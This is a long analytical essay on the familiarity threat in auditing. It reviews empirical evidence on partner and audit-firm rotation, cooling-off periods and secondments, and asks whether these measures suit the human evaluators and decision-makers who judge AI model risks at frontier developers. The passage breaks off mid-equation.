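# Rotation, cooling-off periods and secondments as safeguards against familiarity bias in AI safety decisions

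## What a familiarity threat is and how four measures are meant to reduce it

A reviewer who spends years with the same people learns a lot about them, but may also begin to excuse what a stranger would report. Accountants call this problem the familiarity threat. Rotation, cooling-off periods, secondments and tenure limits are meant to reduce it by managing how long and how closely a reviewer is involved with the organisation under review. Auditors, bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work under one or more of these measures.

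Rotation replaces the reviewer after a set number of years. A cooling-off period makes someone wait before moving between a reviewing body and an organisation it reviews. A secondment brings in someone on loan from another employer, to which they expect to return. A tenure limit caps how many years one person may hold a post. Whether any of these would help at the companies that build the most capable AI models depends first on how familiarity biases reviewers.

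### Two definitions

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes the code of ethics that accountancy bodies adopt for their members. The current text, included in ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), defines the familiarity threat as the danger that, after a long or close relationship with a client or employer, an accountant will be "too sympathetic to their interests or too accepting of their work".

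The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, publishes a parallel standard for government auditors, commonly called the Yellow Book. The current edition is *Government Auditing Standards* (2024). Its section on the subject, *Independence*, defines the threat as the risk that some aspect of a relationship with the audited body's managers or staff, such as its length or a family tie, will lead an auditor to take a position that is not objective. GAO's examples are of relationships that could bias an auditor in the body's favour: senior audit staff with a long association, auditors who accept more than trivial gifts, and a former member of the audit team who now works for the body. Read literally, the definition would also cover an auditor whom long contact has turned against the body.

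IESBA's wording covers an employer as well as a client, so it fits an AI company employee who checks colleagues' work.

Two other threats are closely related to the familiarity threat. A self-interest threat comes from what the reviewer stands to gain or lose, such as a fee, a shareholding or a job offer. A self-review threat arises when reviewers must judge their own or their firm's earlier work or decisions.

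Familiarity and self-interest threats are hard to separate in an audit. An auditor of ten years' standing may be fond of the client's finance director and also fear losing the account, and IESBA lists both as products of long association. A finding that long-serving auditors are lenient would therefore not show that familiarity was the cause, because they could be lenient in order to keep the fee. Whether auditors are aware of the bias doesn't distinguish the two threats either. Moore and Loewenstein, who study the psychology of conflicts of interest, argue that self-interest is also automatic and often unconscious.

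### Independence in fact and in appearance

IESBA and GAO both distinguish two kinds of independence. Independence of mind, or independence in fact, means that the reviewer reaches a conclusion free of influences that compromise judgment. Independence in appearance means that a reasonable outsider who knew the relevant facts would have no good reason to doubt the reviewer's independence of mind.

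GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* gives the example of an auditor who takes part in a federal loan programme and so should not audit it. She might judge the programme with complete fairness, which would make her independent in fact. But anyone who knew about her loan would still wonder whether she had, so she is not independent in appearance. An auditor who has no loan but stays on the same audit for nine years, until she sees the programme's records much as its managers do, has lost independence in fact. An outsider would have little evidence of this except the number of years.

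The rules count years roughly because a person's time in an assignment is easy to look up, while their state of mind can't be inspected. The risk is that a rule makes people look more independent without making them so. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that the American accounting profession tended to answer scandals with cosmetic changes. They also considered the US requirement to rotate the lead audit partner cosmetic, because the client keeps the same audit firm.

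### How long contact turns into leniency

One route is trust. A client's accountant has given correct answers for six years, so the auditor checks the seventh year's answers less closely. She has some reason to do this, since a good record is evidence, but the record stops being evidence once nobody tests it. Trust is the most conscious of the four routes because the auditor knows she is checking less, but she can still fail to notice when the record has stopped being evidence.

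Shared assumptions bias a reviewer less noticeably. After enough years with the same people, a reviewer describes problems in their terms and no longer sees anything odd in practices that would startle a newcomer. Moore and colleagues cite experiments showing how little it takes to create a group whose members favour one another, and a 1995 study by Thompson in which even a superficial affiliation with one side led people to interpret ambiguous information in that side's favour. This bias is almost wholly unconscious, because the reviewer never decides to adopt the group's assumptions.

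People know whom they like, but mostly do not know how liking someone affects their judgment. Part of the effect is conscious, though. Reporting a problem means disappointing someone the reviewer sees every day. The reviewer bears that loss immediately, while the penalty for silence is uncertain and far off. Moore and colleagues note that people who face a choice between a sure loss and a possible larger one tend to risk the larger one.

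Habit is the route Moore and colleagues describe in most detail, under the name escalation of commitment. In the first year, an auditor lets through an accounting practice at the very edge of what the rules allow. In the second, the client goes slightly past the edge, and objecting would mean explaining last year's silence. In the third, the auditor approves a plain violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. The process starts unconsciously, but by the fourth year both are deliberately hiding what they did. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how the audit firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, not as a reconstruction from the audit files.

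They argue more broadly that deliberate corruption is probably the exception and unconscious bias far more common. The most direct evidence comes from *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), an experiment in which 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms judged five cases where the rules left the right accounting unclear. Half read that the company in the case had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second 21%, a statistically significant gap. The two groups' valuations of the disputed items differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

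The cue in that experiment was slight, since nobody met a client or had to defend an answer. The auditors also had reason to be on their guard, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen after its conviction and closure, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". In two further experiments, people who were not professional auditors first argued one side's view of what a company was worth, then gave a private estimate, with money offered for matching a neutral panel of experts. These estimates were also biased, and the researchers concluded that participants believed them.

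If that is right, penalties and reminders to be careful will not do much, since the biased person sees nothing to correct. Rotation doesn't require anyone to recognize their own bias, which is the best argument for it. But the auditors in the same experiment were biased even though they had no history with the companies in the cases, and their years of experience made no difference to the results. A new reviewer whom the client hires will therefore bring some of the same bias.

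### What each measure is supposed to cut

Rotation is meant first to counter habit. A successor has no earlier approvals of her own to defend and has not yet had time to like or trust the people involved. Advocates of rotation also hope she will take a "fresh look" and question what her predecessor had come to accept. In ACCA's reprint of the IESBA code, one partner may lead the audit of a listed company or similar body for seven years in total and must then stay away for five. IESBA calls this absence a "cooling-off period", but "time off the engagement" is clearer because the partner does not change employer. A shorter break does not reset the count, so a partner who leads an audit for four years and takes three off may come back for only three more. During the five years away, the partner may not manage the firm's relationship with the client or advise the client or the audit team on technical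 matters, apart from questions about the partner's last year of work on the audit.

Under partner rotation, the new partner still inherits the firm's past approvals and its fee, and may also pick up the old partner's assumptions if the two work together before the handover, a practice called shadowing. Moore and colleagues therefore suggested rotating the whole firm to stop escalation. A new firm has nothing to cover up, but it also knows much less about the client.

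Cooling-off periods address the liking and shared identity that a person can carry from one employer to another. An audit team finds it harder to be tough on a finance director who was recently a member of the team. The waiting time also weakens a self-interest threat, since a reviewer who cannot take a job with the client next year has less reason to please the client now. Moore and colleagues thought hardly anything could bind auditor and client more effectively than an exchange of staff, and they judged the US limits on it far too weak.

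Secondees are supposed to break up shared assumptions. They bring another organisation's idea of what is normal, and because they expect to return there, the host's approval matters less to their careers. But they can also adopt the host's views and bring them back. IESBA addresses this risk for audit firms, which may lend staff to a client only for a short time, under the client's direction and without management responsibilities. It warns that if a loan brings the firm too close to the views and interests of the client's managers, often no safeguard will help.

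Tenure limits apply to decision-makers, whereas rotation usually applies to reviewers. They are also meant to reduce bias that comes from habit. A person who has approved three products in a row has a stake in all three having been safe, and admitting a doubt about the fourth may call the earlier approvals into question.

IESBA also suggests the milder options of changing a long-serving person's tasks or having someone from outside the team review the work. Where a firm has only a few people with the necessary knowledge, a regulator may exempt it from partner rotation on conditions such as a regular external review.

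### Who judges safety at an AI developer

That exemption is relevant to AI because few people have the necessary skills. Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models. Their internal evaluators test whether a new model has dangerous abilities. Other employees write a risk report, in which they use the test results to argue how much danger remains. A designated officer or committee then decides whether that danger is acceptable, or advises the executives who decide. Outside evaluators also run tests, and some of them, called embedded evaluators, work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff.

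The accountants' rules do not bind any of these people, but contact can make them lenient in all the same ways. Rotation would do less for those who are internal than it does for auditors, since it replaces one employee with another who is paid by the same company. GAO has a separate category, the structural threat, for audit staff who sit within the reporting line of the people they audit.

### What a newcomer has to notice

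IESBA itself says that understanding a client is fundamental to a good audit, so every measure that removes a familiar reviewer removes some skill as well. One of the two most cited definitions of audit quality, according to Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng in *Measuring audit quality*, is DeAngelo's from 1981: the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach and reports it. With the excuses written in, that becomes:

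Problems reported = share noticed × (1 − share excused)

In an invented example, a veteran notices 80% of the problems and excuses 15% of those, so she reports 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%. A newcomer notices 60% and excuses only 5% of those, so reports 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%. To match the veteran while still excusing 5%, the newcomer would have to notice 0.68 ÷ 0.95, or about 72%. Even a newcomer who excused nothing would report only 60%. The two would also report the same share if the veteran excused about 29% of what she noticed.

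The two terms are less separate than they look in the formula. Liking and habit raise the share excused, but trust and shared assumptions lower the share noticed, because the reviewer checks less or no longer finds anything odd. If familiarity had also lowered the share the veteran notices from 80% to 67%, she and the newcomer would tie. The formula also gives trivial and catastrophic problems the same weight and leaves out false alarms, which a newcomer probably raises more often.

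Rotation replaces the veteran with a newcomer, whereas a secondee can work alongside her. On the same invented figures, if their failures to report problems are independent, the pair reports 1 − (0.32 × 0.43), or about 86% of problems. If the secondee reports only what the veteran would have reported anyway, the pair still reports 68%, and the developer has used two scarce experts instead of one.

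## Rotating the audit partner every five years in the United States

Since 2003, US law has barred partners from leading the audit of the same listed company for more than five years in a row. Researchers can use a regulator's confidential records of which partner led each audit from 2008 to 2014 to check whether audits got worse as a partner's fifth year approached and better once a successor took over.

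### From seven years to five

The accounting profession adopted partner rotation in the 1970s, after Congress investigated the industry. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants set a norm of five consecutive years, but in unusual circumstances an audit firm's chief executive could grant two more if another partner did an additional in-depth review. The maximum was therefore seven years, after which the partner had to spend two years off the engagement.

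Congress tightened the limit in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, its response to the bankruptcy of Enron and the collapse of Arthur Andersen. Section 203 covers two people on each audit, the lead partner and a review partner from the same firm who checks the lead partner's work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, applied section 203 with rules that require both partners to leave after five consecutive years and stay away for another five. Years in either role count towards the same limit, so nobody can review an audit for five years and then lead it for five more. The audit firm can stay indefinitely and keep the same staff on the audit.

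Many large audit firms told the SEC that they supported the aim but wanted less time off the engagement, especially for review partners. Other commentators objected that if the absence were short, a partner could serve as the client's "relationship partner" between two terms and never lose touch. Evidence from China, where the absence lasted only two years, favours the longer US period of five years. Firth, Rui and Wu (2012), in *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?*, found that Chinese partners who came back treated their former clients more favourably, as measured by their use of modified opinions, in which an auditor attaches a warning or reservation to the accounts. Companies whose accounts had needed larger corrections just before the two years ran out were also more likely to get their old partner back. Some of the leniency may therefore come from clients seeking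 out a lenient partner, not from old friendship, but a five-year absence makes it harder both to get a partner back and to keep up a friendship.

### Comparing each company with itself

US companies did not have to name their audit partners until 2017. Before then, most researchers had to infer partner changes from indirect evidence or use small samples from a single audit firm. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) uses records from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies. The records cover 3,333 clients of six large audit firms, which together make up about 85% of the US market by value. They include 17,903 client-years (one company's audit for one year) and 3,852 changes of partner, of which 62% came at the five-year limit and the rest earlier. The 2021 journal version, *On the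 Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, has the same main conclusions.

Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so Gipper and colleagues used ten indirect measures. Two are based on accruals, the gap between a company's reported profit and its cash flow. Much of that gap depends on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, and managers can use these estimates to make the accounts look better. Researchers therefore treat large accruals in either direction as a warning sign. Discretionary accruals are what remains after a statistical model subtracts the amount normal for that kind of company.

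Two more proxy measures use restatements, in which a company corrects accounts that its auditor had already approved. One records the year of the error, and the other records the year the company announced the correction, which can be several years later. The remaining measures include warnings that a company may not survive, reports of serious weaknesses in its internal controls, and faults that inspectors found in the audit.

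For most of the measures, Gipper and colleagues estimated an equation of this form:

Measure = β × (years the partner has led this audit) + controls + client effect + year effect + audit-firm-tenure effect

The three effects at the end, known as fixed effects, are meant to rule out other explanations. The client effect gives each company its own baseline, so β is estimated by comparing a company in its partner's first year with the same company in the partner's fifth. The year effect removes anything that affected all companies at once, such as the 2008 financial crisis. The third removes the effect of how many years the company has used the same audit firm, which would otherwise be mixed up with the partner's tenure. The regressions for the two measures based on inspections use an audit-firm effect in place of the client effect, so they compare audits by the same firm rather than one company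 with itself. If familiarity made auditors lenient, β should be positive for the accruals measures and for restated accounts.

| Measure | Average in the sample | Change for each extra year of partner tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Total accruals | 8.9% of assets | 0.00 points |
| Discretionary accruals | 7.2% of assets | −0.05 points |
| Accounts that the company later restated | 17.2% of client-years | −0.2 points |
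| Announcements of a restatement | 5.9% of client-years | −0.5 points (statistically significant) |
| Warnings that the company may not survive | 1.4% of client-years | 0.0 points |
| Reports of serious control weaknesses | 2.9% of client-years | 0.0 points |
| Audits in which PCAOB inspectors found a fault | 34% of inspected audits | +0.5 points |
| Audits in which the firm's own inspectors found a fault | 26% of inspected audits | +0.3 points |

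Only the announcements of restatements changed significantly with tenure. Two scores that estimate the likelihood of fraud or manipulated earnings did not change either.

The estimated effect of partner tenure depends heavily on the choice of model. In a basic version that compares companies within an industry, discretionary accruals fell significantly as the partner's tenure lengthened, which would mean that experienced partners do better audits. The effect shrank by almost half and lost significance once Gipper and colleagues controlled for the client's risk and operations and for audit-firm tenure. It shrank a little more when they compared each company with itself over time. Some earlier American work, including a study of 90 audits by Manry, Mock and Turner (2008), had found the same apparent benefit of experience, and differences between clients may explain at least part of it.

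### How small an effect the tests could find

A finding of no effect is informative only if the test could have detected an effect large enough to matter. Gipper and colleagues put the smallest effect they could detect at 7 basis points of total assets per year of tenure for total accruals and 9 for discretionary accruals (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). For a company with $1 billion in assets, 7 basis points is $700,000 a year, compared with average accruals of about $89 million. This limit is somewhat optimistic, because an effect of exactly that size would reach significance only about half the time. The paper's standard errors imply that the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on total accruals of about 10 basis points, which is still small.

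The inspection results are arguably the more direct measure, because inspectors look at the audit work and not at the client's accounts, but they are much less precise. Inspectors had examined only about a tenth of the client-years. The estimate of +0.5 points a year for PCAOB findings has a margin of error of just under two points either way, so over the four years between a partner's first audit and the fifth, the share of faulty audits could have fallen by about 5 points or risen by about 9.

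A result in a footnote also suggests that audit quality may decline with partner tenure. When Gipper and colleagues counted only the major faults that firms' own inspectors found, the share of audits with such a fault rose by 0.8 percentage points for each year of tenure, from an average of 8.8%. That would add up to about 3 points by the fifth year, which is not trivial. But the p-value was 0.093, and with this many measures it would not be surprising to get one result that strong by chance, so their advice to read it cautiously seems right.

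### Old errors that surfaced after a change

Companies announced restatements more often in the first two years after a change of audit partner. The most natural explanation is that new partners found mistakes their predecessors had missed or let pass, since restatements correct earlier accounts.

Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, reached a similar result using public documents. They identified partners by name from those copied on letters between companies and the SEC. Companies with a new partner discovered and announced more restatements than companies that kept theirs, but the frequency of misstatements did not change. Companies with a new partner also increased their deferred tax valuation allowances, which reduce the recorded value of tax savings that a company may never use. A larger allowance usually means more cautious accounts.

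Neither result explains why the newcomer finds more. She has no earlier approvals to defend, which could be the reason if the escalation hypothesis of Moore and colleagues is right. But she also works longer hours in her first year, and more checking by anyone might turn up more old errors. Gipper and colleagues found that companies were especially likely to announce a restatement when the lead and review partners changed at the same time. These new teams were also more likely to report serious control weaknesses in their first year. Both findings are consistent with more new people bringing a fresher look, but equally consistent with the extra hours.

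It is less clear that new partners prevent new errors. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, studied only changes forced by the five-year rule. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020), they scanned 1.3 million company filings and ended up with 171 such changes between 2003 and 2019. They found no material improvement in audit quality afterwards. The only statistically significant evidence was that accounts may be more likely to contain a material misstatement after a forced change, particularly when the audit firm had not served the client for long. The researchers urge caution because misstatements are rare and the sample is small. If the finding holds up, then taken with the earlier evidence, new partners would appear to excuse fewer of their predecessors' errors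 but also notice fewer current ones.

### What a new partner costs

Audit firms spend more time on a client after a change of partner. Total hours were about 2.2% higher in the new partner's first year than in the third, or about 140 extra hours for the median audit of 6,530 hours. They were still 0.9% higher in the second year. The new partner has to learn the client's business and may want to change the team's testing.

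Meanwhile, first-year fees were about 1.4% lower than third-year fees for the same number of hours, or roughly $19,000 on the median fee of $1.35 million. Gipper and colleagues suggest that a partner who hardly knows the client finds it harder to ask for an increase, and that clients use the change of partner to renegotiate. The discount was clear in cities where audit firms compete hard for clients and insignificant elsewhere, which supports the second explanation. Hours then fall and fees rise over the rest of the cycle, so the audit firm recovers its investment.

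Partners also reduce their own hours as their term runs out. In 2012–2014, when the PCAOB's records counted lead partners' hours separately, lead partners spent about 15% fewer hours on the audit in their fifth year than in their third, a drop of about 45 hours for a partner with the median 293. Review partners cut their hours by about 8%. Bedard and Johnstone (2010), who studied planned hours, had already warned that such a fall could come from learning or from weaker scepticism, and that it is impossible to tell which from hours alone.

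Part of the fall probably comes from the incoming partner shadowing the outgoing one before the handover. For clients with above-median assets, total partner hours rose in the final year of the cycle even though the lead partner's own hours fell, so other partners were evidently putting in more time. The new lead partners' hours at these clients did not rise significantly after the handover, so they seem to have done their learning the year before. At smaller clients there was no sign of shadowing, and the new partner put in the extra hours after taking over. Anecdotally, shadowing can start up to two years before the handover.

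This is inferred from hours, because the records do not list who shadowed whom. The evidence also comes from two periods, because the PCAOB counted all partners' hours together until 2011 and only the lead partner's from 2012. Still, the difference between large and small clients is hard to explain any other way.

Gipper told CPA Practice Advisor that this kind of preparation is a likely reason the fresh look hardly shows up in the data. Shadowing preserves knowledge that would otherwise be lost in rotation, but it can also pass on the old partner's assumptions. Data on hours can't separate these two effects, so this evidence doesn't show how much shadowing weakens the fresh look.

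### Different results from China

The strongest evidence that rotation improves audits comes from China. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, used data on audit adjustments, which are corrections that auditors require companies to make before publishing their accounts. They concluded that mandatory rotation improved audit quality in the years immediately before and after the change of partner.

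Audit adjustments are a better measure than most of how familiarity affects auditors. To make one, an auditor must notice a problem and refuse to excuse it, and familiarity might make the auditor less likely to do either. Published accounts are much less informative, because a clean set may come from a strict auditor or from a company that made no mistakes. Adjustments are also imperfect, because a company that submits worse drafts will receive more of them.

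Lennox and colleagues tested two possible benefits of rotation, a fresh perspective and what they call a peer review effect. A partner who knows that a colleague will soon take over the files has reason to leave nothing embarrassing in them. This effect would raise quality before the handover, whereas a fresh perspective can raise it only afterwards. Comparing the outgoing partner's last year with the new partner's first could therefore be misleading, because both years may be better than those in between and the comparison would show no difference.

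This second problem is less serious in the American data, since Gipper and colleagues estimated hours and fees separately for each year of the cycle. But their main tests of quality fit a straight line through the five years, which would miss a pattern where quality is lower in the middle of the cycle than at either end. American audits could therefore resemble the Chinese ones in this way without the table above showing it.

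Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, followed 273 listed Chinese companies from 2004 to 2011 and found that audits improved in the three years after a mandatory change of audit partner. The improvement was largest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. Audits did not improve where legal institutions were more developed or a few large firms dominated the market. The United States has strong courts, and six firms audit most of its market by value, so this evidence suggests that rotation would add little there.

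### Why quality did not fall

Gipper and colleagues suggest that their main result may arise because five years is too short for familiarity to do much damage, or because other pressures in the United States keep auditors honest regardless of tenure. Quality may also have fallen in ways the measures did not capture.

They argue against the last possibility on the ground that so many different measures agree. This is a fair point about random error but a weaker one about blind spots that the measures share. A restatement happens only if somebody finds the mistake, so a doubtful practice that the partner, the review partner and the client's accountants have all come to accept will never lead to one unless somebody challenges it later. Accruals depend mostly on the client's business, so even a real drop in audit quality may barely move them. A precise estimate of no effect on accruals is therefore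 a much less precise estimate of no effect on quality.

The partners who reach a fifth year are also probably better than average, because firms seem to remove at least some partners after poor work. Of the 3,852 changes, 1,467 came before the five-year limit. Gipper and colleagues separated those with an ordinary explanation, such as retirement, promotion or relocation, from the rest. In the year before an unexplained early change, the client was more likely to have accounts that it later restated, and PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find faults in the audit. There was no such pattern before planned changes. These removals could hide a decline in audit quality over a partner's tenure, because the weakest partners leave before their later years can pull the average down.

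Clients can also cause an early change by getting rid of a partner who challenges their accounting. Gipper and colleagues cite the example of Carl Bass, a partner whom Andersen took off the Enron account before Enron collapsed. Such cases don't seem to be typical, because audits before early changes were unusually poor on average.

Evidence from the Chinese provinces supports the second explanation, outside pressure. American auditors face lawsuits, yearly PCAOB inspections of the large firms, and scrutiny from investors and analysts, so a lenient partner runs a real risk of being noticed by someone outside the firm. If those checks kept quality steady, the American result is weak evidence about places without them. An AI developer whose internal evaluators answer mainly to their own managers would be closer to the Chinese provinces where rotation helped most, although judging a model's risks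 is very different from auditing a company's accounts.

The case for the five-year cap is harder to test, because the law kept partners in the American sample from staying long enough to show the effect of a sixth or tenth year. Not-for-profit organisations provide a partial substitute, since they are exempt from the cap and audit firms that rotate partners there generally do so after seven years. Fitzgerald, Omer and Thompson (2015) examined auditors' reports on the internal controls of these organisations and found signs that partners lose independence as their tenure grows. But not-for-profits also have no shareholders watching them, so the result supports the outside-pressure explanation about as well. Gipper and colleagues do not claim that five years is the best limit, or even that the mandate is justified, and say that a longer term might have produced the same results.

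Even if the cap works, its length would not carry over directly to other kinds of review. An auditor signs one opinion a year, so five years means five approvals. If the damage comes from having past approvals to defend, the number of decisions matters, not the number of years. Someone at an AI developer who signs off three model releases a year would reach a fifth approval in under two years, long before a five-year limit applied.

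## Rotating the whole audit firm in Italy, South Korea and the European Union

A new partner at the same audit firm inherits the firm's past approvals and its interest in future fees. Replacing the whole firm removes both influences, but most of the old team's knowledge of the company leaves with it. Governments have weighed this trade-off differently since the 1970s, and several have adopted firm rotation and later dropped it.

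### Adoptions and reversals

Italy has the longest experience with audit firm rotation. Since 1975 it has required listed companies to replace their audit firm after at most nine years. In 2006 it added a six-year limit for the audit partner, which it raised to seven in 2013. Most other early adopters dropped firm rotation. Canada required it at financial institutions until 1991, and Spain adopted a rule in 1989 but repealed it in 1995, before it took effect. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) lists the Czech Republic and Greece among the countries that abandoned their rules after a short time.

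South Korea, which already required partner rotation, added firm rotation in 2006 and dropped it in 2010. Florio sees the withdrawal as policy agreeing with research, because the Korean studies she reviewed showed worse audits under firm rotation and better ones after it ended. But in other Korean studies, Kwon and colleagues (2014) found no effect on audit quality, and Kim and colleagues (2015) found that compulsory switches led to better audits than voluntary ones.

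The United States discussed mandatory firm rotation but did not adopt it. GAO concluded in 2003 that rotation might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence, given the cost of changing auditors and the knowledge lost. It suggested waiting until the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms had taken full effect. The PCAOB reopened the question in 2011 with a discussion paper and received 684 comment letters, most of them opposed. It never put a formal proposal to a vote. In 2013 the House of Representatives passed the Audit Integrity and Job Protection Act, which would have barred the PCAOB from requiring firm rotation. The bill never became law, but the PCAOB dropped rotation in early 2014.

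The European Union, by contrast, moved toward requiring firm rotation after the 2008 financial crisis. In a 2010 consultation paper, the European Commission argued that partner rotation did not remove the familiarity threat, because a new partner was unlikely to criticise a colleague's work and a departing partner might take clients along. The Commission also hoped that firm rotation would reduce the dominance of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) in the audit market.

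The first EU proposal limited an audit firm to six years with the same company, but the law passed in 2014 allows ten. Member states may extend this to 20 years for companies that put the audit out to public tender, or to 24 for those that hire two firms to audit jointly. The rule has applied since June 2016 to listed companies, banks and insurers, in addition to partner rotation every seven years. An outgoing firm must wait four years before auditing the company again.

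South Africa's audit regulator announced in 2017 that firm rotation would become compulsory in 2023. In May 2023 the country's Supreme Court of Appeal set the rule aside, holding that the regulator had exceeded its powers. The judgment has no bearing on whether firm rotation works. Harber and colleagues (2022) interviewed the chairs of audit committees, the board members who oversee the audit, at companies that had already changed firms in anticipation of the rule. The chairs said the new firm's fresh perspective had been better than they expected and the loss of the old firm's knowledge less harmful. Because these companies had chosen to move early, their chairs may have been more open to rotation than most.

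### What 128 studies add up to

Florio collected English-language research from 2000 to 2022 and kept 128 empirical studies of compulsory rotation: 80 on firm rotation, 28 on partner rotation and 20 on both. Two assistants classified each study by whether its results favoured rotation.

| Result | Published 2000–2015 | Published 2016–2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 18 | 25 | 43 |
| Unfavourable | 20 | 21 | 41 |
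| Neutral | 14 | 19 | 33 |
| Mixed | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| All studies | 56 | 72 | 128 |

The lead for favourable results since 2016 is small enough to be due to chance. Counting results this way also gives a survey of 21 people the same weight as an analysis of tens of thousands of audits.

Where the studies were done matters more. Of the 80 studies on firm rotation alone, 52 come from countries that have never required it, including 26 from the United States. With no compulsory switches to study, most American researchers compared short audit relationships with long ones, and they generally found better accounts and less fraud in the long ones.

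This comparison is a poor guide to what a rotation rule would do. Where rotation isn't required, companies often change auditors because something went wrong. A company may have quarrelled with its old auditor over the accounts, or gone looking for a more lenient one. The accounts in a first-year audit may therefore be poor for reasons unrelated to the new auditor's inexperience.

Results from countries that have had the rule are more favourable. In Brazil, Italy, Nigeria and Turkey, researchers who used company accounts found no harm to audit quality, and they found improvements more often than no effect. These results also have a selection problem, because governments may keep the rule where it works and repeal it where it doesn't. Indonesia and South Korea, where Florio reports the clearest harm, both repealed it.

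The classification may also contain errors. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) studied firm rotation in Italy, and two later papers report that they found weaker accounts in a new firm's early years. Florio instead reports that they found an improvement, but only among clients of smaller audit firms. One disputed reading would not change the totals much, but a few could change which side is ahead, because the count is 43 studies to 41.

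### Rotation in the laboratory

Experimenters can impose rotation at random, which avoids the problem that troubled companies switch auditors more often. Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001), in *An experimental investigation of retention and rotation requirements*, had participants play managers and auditors in a repeated market. They compared four regimes: no restrictions, compulsory rotation, compulsory retention for a set time, and both rules together. Auditors were less willing to issue reports biased in the manager's favour in the two regimes that included rotation.

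The players in such a market have money at stake but no long acquaintance, so the experiment is evidence about the self-interest threat. An auditor who will lose the client anyway has less to gain by pleasing it. The experiment does not show how much rotation would help a reviewer whose only bias came from liking the people reviewed.

In *The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers on Audit Quality*, Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2015) found that rotation improved audits when auditors had to assess whether the manager was honest, but made them worse when auditors had to assess whether the manager was dishonest. One plausible explanation is that an already suspicious auditor learns something useful by watching the same manager over several rounds, and this knowledge is lost when auditors rotate. People who test AI models for dangerous abilities arguably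 start from suspicion, so they may have less to gain from rotation than ordinary auditors.

Other experimenters have tested independence in appearance by asking investors and other users of accounts how far they trust an auditor. Firm rotation did not make auditors look noticeably more independent than partner rotation did. In Germany, Quick and Schmidt (2018) found that auditors looked more independent under a ten-year limit than under a 24-year one, which suggests that the EU's extensions reduce the reassurance the rule was meant to provide.

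### What a new firm puts on its list

Auditors of listed companies in the EU now have to publish their key audit matters, the issues that needed most of their attention, such as whether the company has overvalued a business it bought. These are useful for studying the fresh look a new audit firm brings because they show where the auditor concentrated, whereas a standard audit opinion shows only whether the company passed.

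Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, compared each company's list with the previous year's. The sample covers 1,542 non-financial companies in 29 European countries from 2018 to 2022, or 6,103 company-years. The companies changed audit firm 555 times and changed partner within the same firm 1,089 times.

| Average per audit report | No change | New partner, same firm | New firm |
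|---|---|---|---|
| Matters listed | 2.47 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| Matters added since last year | 0.53 | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| Matters dropped since last year | 0.61 | 0.71 | 1.12 |
| Share of the list that is new | 19% | 22% | 37% |

These differences remain after adjusting for the company's size, losses, audit fees, country and industry, and for the year. A new firm raised the share of new matters by 18.2 percentage points, and a new partner raised it by 2.9. Both effects are statistically significant, but only the first is large. Researchers in South Africa and China also found that the list of matters changed with a new firm but not with a new partner.

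Only 101 of the 555 switches came when a company had reached its legal limit. The effect was almost the same for these compulsory switches (19.2 points) as for the nominally voluntary ones (18.0 points), but Federsel notes that many of the companies in the second group may have switched before the deadline forced them to.

Shadowing may partly explain why new partners change so little. A new partner also inherits most of the team, the firm's standard methods and its complete files on the client. EU law requires firms to rotate their senior staff gradually so that they do not all leave at once. This smooths the handover but gives the newcomer few chances to start from scratch.

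A changed list, however, is not proof of a better one. Suppose a company has four serious risks and its auditor has been listing two of them, revenue and the value of a subsidiary. A new firm lists revenue and a tax dispute. The old firm may have grown used to the company's explanation of the tax dispute, in which case the new firm has brought a fresh look. But the new firm may not yet understand why the subsidiary is a worry, or it may list tax disputes at most of its clients. The data would show the same change in all three cases, with one matter added and one dropped.

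Some evidence supports the third possibility. Rousseau and Zehms (2024) found that the matters British auditors list at a new client resemble those they already list at their other clients. New firms also have a commercial reason to look different from their predecessors, although regulators check the lists. New firms dropped about as many matters as they added, so the average list stayed about the same length, but this is only weak evidence that they noticed no more problems than their predecessors. Auditors are supposed to list only the most significant issues, so a firm that noticed more problems might not publish a longer list.

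A better test would be whether errors in the accounts later turned up in the added matters. Federsel did not examine audit quality. The closest result is from Taiwan, where Lin and Yen (2022) found that partner rotation had no general effect on discretionary accruals, but that these accruals were lower when the new partner had also changed the list of matters. That fits the idea that some changes reflect real scrutiny, although the study covers only one country and the rotation of partners rather than whole firms.

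### Whether the accounts improve

Italy is a good place to compare firm and partner rotation because it requires both. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, studied 227 listed non-financial companies there from 2006 to 2012, or 1,100 company-years. The companies had 150 compulsory changes of partner, of which 76 came with a new firm and 74 did not. A new firm always brings a new partner, so Horton and colleagues separated the two effects with an equation of this form:

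Measure = a × (new partner) + b × (new firm) + controls + company effect + year effect

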